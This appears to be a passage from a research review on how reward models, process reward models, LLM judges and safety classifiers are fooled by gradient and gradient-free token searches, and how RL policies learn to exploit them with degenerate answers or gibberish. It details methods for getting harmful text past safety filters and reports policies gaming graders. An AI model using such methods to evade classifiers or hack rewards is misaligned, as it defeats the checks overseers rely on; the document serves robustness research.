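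The Qwen setup was also harder to search with gradients. Its reward is the lowest of several step scores, so the gradient reflects only the step that currently scores lowest. The added tokens also went in a different place, between the problem and the solution, because tokens after the first wrong step would not have affected the score. Tiwari and colleagues describe the free-vector test only for Skywork-1.5B, so we can't tell whether the restriction to real tokens protected the larger models or whether free vectors would have failed too.

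One effective string is enough to show that Skywork-1.5B is vulnerable, but eight solutions and one random seed are too few to show that the other two are robust.

### Reinforcement learning against the same models

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 on AIME 2024 problems, using the score from a process reward model as the only reward. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so it needs the scores but not their gradient.

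A policy trained against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had resisted the token search, reached a reward of 1.0 within 100 training steps while its accuracy fell to zero. It had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so a reward model trained to locate the first wrong step has nothing to penalise.

The sentence is also made of ordinary tokens, so short, real text with the maximum reward did exist. The token search couldn't reach it because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution, which left the flaw in place. The policy generated the whole response, so it could leave the mathematics out.

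Against Skywork-1.5B, the policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. It wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after the rewording, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% can hardly reflect much better reasoning, because accuracy was so low.

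A policy this small had little chance of solving AIME problems, so it had few opportunities to earn a higher reward by answering correctly. A more capable policy might also have improved at mathematics. Even so, the runs show that resisting one token search does not guarantee that a reward model will resist optimisation.

Simpler tests, with no optimisation, suggest why the Qwen model was so easy to satisfy. Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to alter solutions in eight ways and compared the rewards before and after. Inserting a false assumption cut the average reward by 0.78 on the Qwen model, but removing the problem statement altogether cut it by only 0.07. A model that hardly notices a missing question is probably checking each step for errors without asking whether the steps answer anything. Skywork-7B reacted less to the false assumption, with a fall of 0.15, and more to the missing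 question, with a fall of 0.20. (For solutions paired with the wrong question, the paper contradicts itself. Its discussion describes Skywork as the stricter model, while its averages show the larger fall for Qwen.)

Rewording, reordering or changing the length of ordinary solutions moved the average reward by at most 0.04 on either model, but rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered the reward by 0.169 on Skywork-1.5B. The two tests used Skywork models of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference. Training had also selected the policy's wording for its effect on the reward, and a feature can affect the reward much more in text chosen by an optimiser than in ordinary text.

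### Searching without a gradient

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that the text searches they tested solved at most 11% of tasks known to have solutions within the same number of tokens, while their image attacks always succeeded. Text searches have improved since then, and some of the improvement doesn't depend on gradients.

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search methods using the same amount of compute for each. One set of experiments used four embedding models of the kind used as dense retrievers. Each search looked for a 30-token string that, when added to a passage, would move the passage's vector as close as possible to the vectors of a chosen group of queries. The compute limit was enough for about 350 steps of GCG.

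Gradient-guided searches over real tokens did best across 96 tasks. The top three were PAL, with an average rank of 2.31, MAC, with 2.48, and GCG, with 3.14. PAL and MAC are variants of GCG. PAL changes how the search samples candidates, and MAC carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. The three methods are not statistically distinguishable, because their average ranks would have to differ by 2.03.

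Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran all 14 methods on four language models, where the goal was to make a prescribed response more likely. These tests included a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, so it proposes swaps at random and relies entirely on checking them. This version ranked about fifth on average, level with GCG. PAL with its gradient ranked about third, a statistically significant difference. Gradients therefore helped, but a well-designed search without them could match GCG, the standard gradient-guided search.

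Batch size may be part of the explanation. GCG scored 512 candidates before each move, and the blind search only 32. If one random swap in 100 improves the score, a batch of 512 contains about five improvements, of which GCG keeps only the best. Sixteen batches of 32 need the same number of forward passes, and each has a 28% chance of containing an improvement, so the blind search can make about four improvements, each building on the last. The gradient's shortlist should become more valuable as the string gets better and improving swaps become rarer.

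The relaxation methods, GBDA and PEZ, did worse than most searches over real tokens. PEZ optimises free vectors and converts them to nearby real tokens at every step. HotFlip, which relies on the first-order estimate without checking it, came last. The ranking on embedding models was very similar, with a correlation of 0.94.

This result weakens the evidence that the larger process reward models are robust. Tiwari and colleagues attacked them with Gumbel-softmax, the same kind of relaxation as GBDA. A search that scores real tokens directly might do better, as it did for Tamber and colleagues on ordinary reward models with up to 8 billion parameters.

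The small gap between gradient-guided swaps and simple edits in Tamber and colleagues' tests suggested that the gradient is helpful but replaceable, and other comparisons support this. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, random search was slightly worse than GCG at finding short prompts but led to the same conclusions about which texts a model had memorised.

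*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared searches that replace words to fool text classifiers. Many of them first rank the words by importance and replace the most important ones first. Ranking words by how much deleting each one changed the classifier's score worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient. As in the paraphrasing attack on reward models, the gradient here only helps choose which word to replace, not what to replace it with. The best method also depended on the number of queries available. With few queries, ranking the words once often worked best, while with more, searches that repeatedly revised earlier choices could do better.

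"Gradient-free" can also describe a much weaker attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) includes a baseline attack that adds ten random tokens to a text and, after each failure, draws ten new ones. Since it never builds on a partial success, its success rate indicates how common adversarial strings are. The blind search in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison makes small changes and keeps those that work, so it can reach strings far too rare to find by chance.

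A search that needs only scores also works on models whose weights are secret. Ben-Tov and Sharif used random search against an embedding model that OpenAI offers only as an online service. They added ten passages to a collection of 8 million, and at least one of those passages appeared in the top ten results for more than 70% of held-out queries.

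## How do safety classifiers hold up under the same search?

A search against a safety classifier can stop once the score crosses the threshold, whereas a search against a reward model can always look for a higher score. But the classifier search is more limited in how it can change the text, because it has to keep the harmful content intact.

### The threshold and the content

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe an attack on a text model as a goal plus a set of constraints. For someone who wants a harmful text $x$ to pass a classifier with threshold $\tau$, the task is to find an altered text $x'$ with

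$$p(x')<\tau\quad\text{and}\quad C(x')=1,$$

where $C(x')$ is 1 if $x'$ keeps the content that made $x$ harmful and 0 otherwise.

The threshold determines how far the search has to lower $z$. For a text with $z=4$, which the classifier rates as 98% likely to be harmful, the search has to lower $z$ by 4 if the threshold is 0.5, by 6.9 if it is 0.05, and by 10.2 if it is 0.002. An operator can therefore make every attack harder without retraining by lowering the threshold, but this also blocks more harmless text. A reward model used in training has no such setting, because the policy learns from the score itself. Token attacks usually stop once they reach their goal, as Roth and colleagues describe, so many successful texts probably end up only just past the threshold, where a slightly stricter one would catch them.

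The content constraint is harder to handle because no program can check it reliably. One alternative is to leave the harmful passage unchanged and let the search edit only some added tokens, where the gradient can propose any token in the vocabulary. If the search edits the passage itself, either the edits must be restricted, for example to synonyms, or a person must check the result.

Loose restrictions can make an attack look much better than it is. Morris and colleagues examined two gradient-free attacks that swap words for synonyms, and asked people whether they agreed that the altered texts kept their meaning. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, on a scale where 4 means "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". When they tightened the similarity limits on one of the attacks and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

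Someone evading a safety classifier wouldn't lose much if the text became ungrammatical, because it could still be harmful. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) separates keeping the content recognisable from keeping the change small. It considers attacks on images of handwritten digits that only do the first, such as drawing a line across the picture while leaving the digit readable. The equivalent in text is a harmful passage followed by a row of strange tokens.

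### A detector of unfair contract clauses

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with harmless content. The researchers trained a classifier to find unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service, using 100 contracts that legal experts had labelled. A company that wanted to keep such a clause would have a motive to evade the detector. The researchers used Wallace and colleagues' search to look for universal triggers, and inserted them into unfair clauses. The table gives the detector's accuracy on those clauses, which was 80.1% without a trigger.

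| Trigger | At the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens, any | 56.7% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| 3 tokens, no word fragments | 58.4% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| 5 tokens, any | 31.4% | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| 5 tokens, no word fragments | 37.1% | 46.6% | 48.1% |
| 8 tokens, any | 12.8% | 16.9% | 19.2% |
| 8 tokens, no word fragments | 13.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% |

(The paper also gives 80.1% as the detector's F1 score on unfair clauses, a measure that combines missed clauses and false alarms, so the starting accuracy may be slightly off.)

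Length mattered far more than the ban on word fragments and special symbols, which weakened the attack by only a few points. The ban did make the triggers harder to notice. When 19 volunteers tried to pick out the altered sentence from a group of four, they were 21% more accurate and 19% faster if the search could use any token. However, nobody checked whether the altered clause would still have the same legal effect. The effect seems likely to stay the same with "witness should testify" at the start of a clause, but less likely to with eight stray words in the middle.

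Part of the weakness could be found from the training data, without gradients. Adding eight words typical of fair clauses, including "information", "payment" and "please", reduced accuracy to about 60%, while an eight-token trigger from the search reduced it to between 13% and 23%. The search also worked in the other direction, cutting accuracy on fair clauses from 97.7% to 9.0%, so the detector wasn't just labelling all odd text as fair.

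### People with a search tool

In 2022, before greedy coordinate gradient existed, Ziegler and colleagues used people to enforce the content constraint. Contractors tried to write story continuations that contained an injury but scored below 0.05 on the team's injury filter.

The contractors' tool divided the search into steps much as the later paraphrasing attack on reward models did. It highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients to show where a change might affect the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a token, a masked language model suggested replacements that fit the context, and the tool sorted them by how much each one lowered the score. The contractor then chose one that kept the injury in the story.

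Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier three times. They first added examples that contractors had written without the tool, then GPT-3 paraphrases of those examples, and finally examples made with the tool. The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find one new error.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
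| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find an error, but they still found errors. The improvement did not show up in an ordinary test on about 100,000 new story continuations. Of the 2,447 that contained injuries, the original classifier missed two and the retrained versions missed two or three.

The remaining errors also seemed milder. The worst error sampled from the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final classifier implied that a character's father had died. But this comparison is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. When members of the research team used the tool, they found more explicit injuries than the contractors had, so the doubled times partly reflect the contractors' methods.

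Ziegler and colleagues set the finished filter's threshold as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse, at about 0.002. The filter then rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, which did little damage because the language model could write another one. A classifier that screens people's requests can't generate a replacement for a harmless request it rejects, so its threshold can't be nearly as strict.

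### Classifiers of many sizes

Howe and colleagues kept the content intact more simply, by adding ten tokens after the text and letting GCG change only those. They checked a sample by hand to confirm that the added tokens hadn't changed the correct label. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the original text correctly and the extended text wrongly.

Each classifier was a language model trained on 20,000 examples of a single task. The models came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Two of the six tasks were recognising spam and judging whether a film review is positive. Two were artificial tasks, checking whether two passwords match and identifying the longer of two words. The last two used Anthropic's preference data. In one, the classifier had to pick the more helpful of two conversations, and in the other, the more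 harmless.

Larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on the word length task, model size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

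The helpfulness and harmlessness classifiers are the closest to reward models, since they learn from the same kind of comparison. They were also among the easiest to attack. Howe and colleagues chose the length of the search for each task so that success rates would not all be close to 0% or 100%. They used ten steps of GCG for spam, film reviews and passwords, but only two steps, or 256 candidate strings, for helpfulness and harmlessness. However, none of the helpfulness and harmlessness classifiers reached 75% accuracy on unaltered text, so many of their correct answers were probably near-ties that a small change to the text could reverse.

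Adversarial training made the classifiers much harder to attack. In each round, Howe and colleagues ran GCG on 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary text. They lengthened the search from 8 steps to 64 as training went on. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text generally held steady or improved. The protection also held against a 128-step GCG search, twice as long as any used in training.

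The protection carried over less well to different kinds of attack. Training against GCG protected the classifiers against BEAST, a weaker search that builds its string from tokens that are likely under a language model. Larger models also kept most of their robustness when the ten tokens moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. When the tokens moved to the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model, though that test used only one training run per model. The classifiers may have learned, in part, to give less weight to the end of the text, where every adversarial string in their training had been.

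Training classifiers on random tokens was a poor substitute for training them on strings found by search. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia runs and found that no classifier trained on random tokens reduced GCG's success rate to 10% on any of the four tasks he examined. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. The strings found by search evidently exploit weaknesses that random strings rarely trigger.

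### How the costs of attack and defence grow

Success rates rose smoothly with the compute spent on the search. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the compute, the line that Howe and colleagues fit to their results is equivalent to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the classifier and the attack. The left-hand side is the odds of success. Suppose $a=1$ and a short search succeeds 1% of the time. A search ten times as long would then succeed about 9% of the time, one a hundred times as long about 50%, and one a thousand times as long about 91%. A developer who sees a 1% success rate in a brief test shouldn't assume that a patient attacker will do no better.

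Adversarial training lowers the attack's success rate at every level of search compute. In spam classification, a search using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same search succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues estimated the compute $A$ an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the developer has used compute $D$ on adversarial training. $A$ grows roughly in proportion to $D^s$, where $s$ is the slope of the line on a log-log plot. On spam, $s$ was below 1 at every model size. With $s=0.5$, for example, doubling the adversarial training compute would raise the compute the attacker needs by only 41%. Larger models took more compute to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues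 think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

$A$ is the compute needed to attack one text, while the developer uses $D$ once to protect the classifier on every text. This favours the developer, so a slope below 1 doesn't by itself mean that attacks take little compute. The exception is when the attacker finds a universal trigger, like the ones for contract clauses, and can reuse it without further search.

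Canale used the same data to estimate how much adversarial training compute a model of a given size needs before a fixed attack, GCG with 128 steps, succeeds at most 10% of the time. For spam, this compute grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. Pretraining a Pythia model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute, so the defence takes a smaller share of pretraining compute as models grow. The share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest of the eight models he examined to 0.03% for the largest, which has 2.6 billion parameters.

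The exponent may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave small models more rounds of training and strengthened the attack more slowly, which probably inflated the compute needed to defend them. The four smallest models were all trained the same way, but their results are compatible with any exponent from −0.37 to 0.87. The calculation also assumes a fixed attack of 128 steps, and attackers are unlikely to stop there if a classifier protects something valuable.

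### Toxicity filters and commercial safeguards

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked toxic comment classifiers with a relaxation method that moves the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, then replaces them with the nearest suitable tokens. In one case, changing "observations" to "terms" in an insulting sentence made it pass as non-toxic, though it was still insulting. Across four classifiers, the attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of the texts. The paper also reports that attacks reduce accuracy to nearly zero, but that figure covers only the texts where the attack had already worked.

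Even the success rates are weaker evidence about evasion than they seem, because they also count harmless texts that the attack caused a classifier to label as toxic. Against one classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, the attack succeeded on 5,026 of 7,400 texts, but only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic, so at least 88% of the successes were false alarms. An attacker might want false alarms to get someone else's comments removed, but false alarms don't show how easily toxic comments get through. The results for the two classifiers trained on the ToxiGen dataset are better evidence, because about half of their test texts were toxic. The attack succeeded on 61% and 69% of those texts.

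*AprielGuard* (2025), from a developer of commercial safeguards, presents a small language model for moderating content. It reports good results on collections of known adversarial prompts but leaves robustness to new or adaptive attacks for future work. Results on a fixed collection don't show how a classifier would fare against a search aimed at it.

Anthropic has tested its safeguards against people trying to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that screen both the requests to a chatbot and its answers. On a sample of the testers' prompts, the chatbot with ordinary safety training gave a seriously harmful answer about 14% of the time. Screening requests reduced this to 2%, and screening answers as well reduced it to 0.5%. With no safety training and no classifiers, the figure was only 16%, so most of the prompts would have failed anyway.

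One likely reason is the content constraint. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how two methods of disguising requests affected the chatbot's abilities. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets a disguised request past the classifier may therefore receive a much worse answer, although the gap between the two methods suggests that better disguises would reduce accuracy less.

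Cunningham and colleagues set the main classifiers' thresholds to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, a far looser standard than the story filter's. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on a newer one that reads each answer together with the request. The newer design's rate per attempt was about half the older one's, but so few cases are weak evidence of an improvement. If the two designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about a quarter of the time.

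The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. These testers could only send queries and read the responses, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would resist a search that uses their gradients. Experts working outside the bounty programme found general methods that worked against an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

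## Does reinforcement learning find such inputs too?

A successful token search doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find the same strings. A policy learns only from responses it samples, it starts out writing fluent text, and a KL penalty often discourages it from moving away from such text. How much protection this gives depends on how unlikely the strings are and whether training can lead the policy towards them.

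### How unlikely the strings are

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran a faster variant of greedy coordinate gradient for 1,000 steps against the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a 133-token string with a high reward. To measure how far this string was from ordinary text, they computed the probability that the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat would write it, which was roughly $10^{-582}$ (a natural logarithm of about −1,340).

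That averages about 10.1 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token. Choosing every token at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would give 10.4 nats per token, so the chat model was only slightly more likely than random choice to produce each token.

*AdvJudge-Zero* makes the same point with perplexity, the effective number of equally likely choices per token. It reports perplexities between a million and a hundred million for gradient-based attacks and says a real policy would never sample such strings. Its own attack strings, which fool language models that judge answers, have perplexities between 1 and 100. A three-token string with a perplexity of 10 appears in about one in a thousand responses, so even a short training run will sample it.

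Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the sampling argument in training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems, with no KL penalty and with a language model judge as the only source of reward. The judge accepted or rejected each answer after comparing it with a reference solution. Many such judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

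Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer (its rate $p$) and how often the judge accepted it (the false-positive rate $f$). If the policy samples $N$ responses per step, the expected number of rewarded exploits is

$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,f.$$

The original policy produced worthless answers of these kinds in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At 256 responses per step, exposure would be below 0.03 such answers per step, even if the judge accepted all of them. A policy with no special preparation did not exploit the judge in 300 training steps.

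Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy to produce each kind of worthless answer between 0.3% and 4% of the time. In 12 of the 33 main runs that started from these policies, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The exploit with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in any main run. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, states more generally that a systematic error is exploitable only if the policy can reach the input that triggers it.

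All 12 of these runs used hard problems and, like Tiwari and colleagues' runs, trained with GRPO. When the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses to one prompt, each accepted response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. This is about 1.9 when $q$ is 0.2, as on the hard problems, and 0.7 when $q$ is 0.64, as on the easy ones. A successful exploit therefore gets a larger advantage when the policy seldom succeeds without one, which may partly explain why Tiwari and colleagues' small policy found an exploit so quickly.

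Starting exposure doesn't fully determine which exploit prevails. In three further runs, a second exploit later overtook the first, though its starting exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. A yes-or-no judge also gives no credit for an exploit that nearly works. A reward model returns a number, so a small oddity of the right kind can raise a response's score slightly, which makes it more likely that training will reach strange strings gradually.

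### Exploits found without help

Other policies have found exploits without any preparation. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 72-billion-parameter judge and a KL penalty weight of 0.01. The policy stopped solving problems, and 94% of its responses to new questions were just "Thought Process:". The judge accepted about 90% of all its responses.

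Chance affects whether reinforcement learning finds such inputs. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports ten training runs with the same 30-billion-parameter judge on each of two sets of mathematics problems. Five runs on one set and three on the other collapsed into wrong answers that the judge accepted, although nobody had shown the policy an attack string. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained to search for information learned to put increasingly complex code-like strings into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge.

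In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues report the case most like a token search. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with no KL penalty. Fixed rules checked each answer, and a small language model rechecked the answers the rules rejected. The reward agreed with GPT-4o's separate assessment for about 450 iterations and then surged, and GPT-4o's assessment later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text.

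The scale of this run may have helped. Each batch contained 8,192 responses, so the policy had produced about 3.7 million by iteration 450, if each iteration used one full batch. A pattern that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about 370 times in that many, compared with about eight times in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. (Each appearance would also count for less, because the update averages over a larger batch.)

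Huang and colleagues made the exploited grader by fine-tuning a small language model. In the same set-up, reinforcement learning did not exploit the original model, even though that model accepted many worthless answers when tested directly. Reinforcement learning also did not exploit a grader that gives its verdict without reasoning first.

### Gibberish learned from scores alone

These exploits fooled graders that compare an answer with a reference solution. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues used reinforcement learning against ordinary reward models, which have no reference solution to consult. Their attack, called TOMPA, places a fixed substitution table between the policy and the reward model:

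1. The policy writes a response.
2. A program replaces every token with another one from the table.
3. The reward model scores the resulting text as an answer to the original prompt.
4. GRPO uses the score to adjust the probabilities of the tokens that the policy originally wrote.

The attack needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients, and it applies no KL penalty. Bukharin and colleagues had also trained a policy to attack reward models, but that policy wrote readable text. The substitution is meant to extend the search beyond readable text.

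Zhang and colleagues tried two tables. One shuffles the vocabulary at random, except for special control tokens. The other matches tokens by ID number. If the policy is Qwen3-8B and the reward model is based on Llama, token 5,000 in Qwen's list becomes token 5,000 in Llama's, which is usually an unrelated piece of text.

Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and testing used 100 other prompts with eight responses each. The targets were two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, and the Llama-based one ranked first on RewardBench 2. The table gives the average reward and the share of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

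| Text scored | Llama-based model: reward | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: reward | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |
| TOMPA, another model's token IDs | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |

The shuffled-vocabulary policy beat GPT-5 by 26.3 points on the Llama-based model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large implies that about one person in 260 billion would prefer GPT-5's answer. When prompted for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the policy repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments of several languages. This response scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

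These are plainly errors, because the comparison is with a competent answer to the same prompt, which Christian and colleagues' results lacked. None of the 800 random responses outscored GPT-5 on the Llama-based model, which also supports the claim that high-scoring gibberish is rare among random strings. A policy can still learn to produce it almost every time.

Before training, the policy's shuffled responses averaged −18.15, well below random tokens, and only nine of 800 scored above GPT-5. Training then raised the average past GPT-5's level to 43.78. This shows that a policy that starts with low scores can reach extreme strings by following improvements in score, without gradients from the reward model.

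Zhang and colleagues cut off the responses from the token-ID attack on the Llama-based model at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what remained. The shortest pieces had negative rewards, and even the first 1,792 tokens averaged only about 7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. Zhang and colleagues infer that the high reward depends on the sequence being long enough.

It could also depend on how the sequence ends. The policy was trained on full-length responses, so it may have learned an ending that only works in the last few positions, and every cut removes it. Scoring only the last 256 tokens would help separate the two explanations.

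### What the substitution table changes

The substitution table makes TOMPA a good test of the search claim but a much weaker test of the training claim. In ordinary training, the reward model receives the policy's fluent answers unchanged, so the policy is most likely to get a higher reward by writing a better answer or exploiting a bias towards a readable feature, such as length or formatting.

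A shuffled vocabulary turns the policy's fluent answers into gibberish before they reach the reward model. For the reward model to receive a good answer, the policy would have to write the one string of odd tokens that the table turns into that answer, which it would almost never sample. The reward model is therefore far more likely to receive gibberish than a good answer, which is the reverse of the usual situation. TOMPA shows that a policy that starts among gibberish can find gibberish with a very high reward, but not that a policy that starts among good answers would abandon them.

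An ordinary policy may have to accept lower rewards before it reaches such inputs. Random tokens score far below GPT-5's answers, so adding a few to a good answer probably lowers its score. Training would then discourage the policy from adding odd tokens, unless some of them raised the score immediately. Tamber and colleagues' search found many tokens that did, but it started from rejected responses and tested 256 edits at every step, whereas a policy tries only the edits it happens to sample.

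Zhang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a run with the same reward model and settings but no substitution table. Huang and colleagues' policy did reach meaningless text without a table, which is evidence that this can happen, although their grader was a language model that accepts or rejects answers.

The published example of the token-ID attack repeatedly contains a reserved token with no assigned meaning, probably as an artefact of the table. Qwen's vocabulary is longer than Llama's, and the table maps every surplus ID to this token, the last in Llama's list. An ordinary policy would hardly ever produce it, but the attack doesn't depend on it, because the shuffled vocabulary left special tokens alone and scored even higher.

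### What a KL penalty would charge

TOMPA also ran without a KL penalty. With penalty weight $\beta$ and reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the usual objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

If the policy always answers a prompt with the same response $y$, the KL term equals $-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The penalty is therefore larger for responses that are less likely under the reference model.

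Suppose an ordinary policy, with no substitution table, produced a 2,048-token response like TOMPA's, and the reference model gave each token a probability of one in a million. The KL cost would be

$$2{,}048\times\ln(10^6)\approx 28{,}300\text{ nats}.$$

The reward gain over GPT-5's answers is 26.3 points. Gibberish would therefore pay only if $\beta$ were below $26.3/28{,}300$, or about 0.0009. For comparison, *REBEL* (2024) used a weight of 0.05 in experiments on summarising text. At that weight, the gibberish would cost about 1,400 points. (Reward models use different scales, so the same weight can be strict with one model and lenient with another.)

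The one-in-a-million probability per token is a guess, but it isn't wildly pessimistic. Kwa and colleagues measured 10.1 nats per token for their string. At that rate, the response would total about 20,600 nats and the break-even weight would be about 0.0013.

Repetition could lower the penalty a great deal, because a language model usually assigns a high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times. Suppose the response repeats a block of 20 tokens, and each token has a probability of one in a million in the first two copies and 90% after that. The first 40 tokens then add 553 nats, and the remaining 2,008 add only 212. The total is about 764 nats, which raises the break-even weight to 0.034. A weight of 0.01 would then be too small to rule out the gibberish, although 0.05 would still be enough.

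TOMPA's published examples repeat fragments, but less regularly than this. If the assumed probabilities are about right, their actual penalty is between the two estimates. Running the reference model on the strings would be enough to measure it.

The policy can also save by varying its output. The best policy for the objective above has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

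so many unlikely strings with high rewards can add up. If ten different tokens worked equally well at every position, the first estimate would fall by 2.3 nats per token, to about 23,600 nats. This helps much less than repetition.

Short, readable exploits incur a far smaller penalty than long gibberish. In Lyu and colleagues' sample, the 14 kinds of worthless answer together made up about one response in 9,200. Switching entirely to an answer that rare incurs a penalty of about 9 nats, or 0.09 points at a weight of 0.01, while an accepted answer earns 1 point. The penalty in Zhao and colleagues' run was therefore probably much too weak to prevent the collapse to "Thought Process:", though it would have far outweighed the reward for 2,048 tokens of unrepetitive gibberish.

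### When the penalty fails completely

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty favors gibberish only if the extra reward from gibberish outweighs the penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

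The proof makes very high rewards slightly more common. Take the responses that score above $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. Each adds at least $t$ to the average when it occurs, so together they add about $c$ or more. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(R>t)}.$$

The table shows this calculation for a gain of at least about 10 points ($c=10$) with a heavy tail, where $\Pr(R>t)=t^{-3}$, and with a light, exponential tail.

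| Threshold $t$ | New probability of scoring above $t$ | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, higher thresholds make the same gain almost free. With the exponential tail, the cost stays at about 10 nats.

If the highest rewards come from errors rather than quality, the policy gains reward without giving better answers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. But they also proved that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

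They used token search to try to find out which case applies to real reward models. Random sampling is little help in studying extreme rewards because it rarely produces them. Rewards for 16,000 responses written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, while rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. The search went further into the tail, but its best string scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model.

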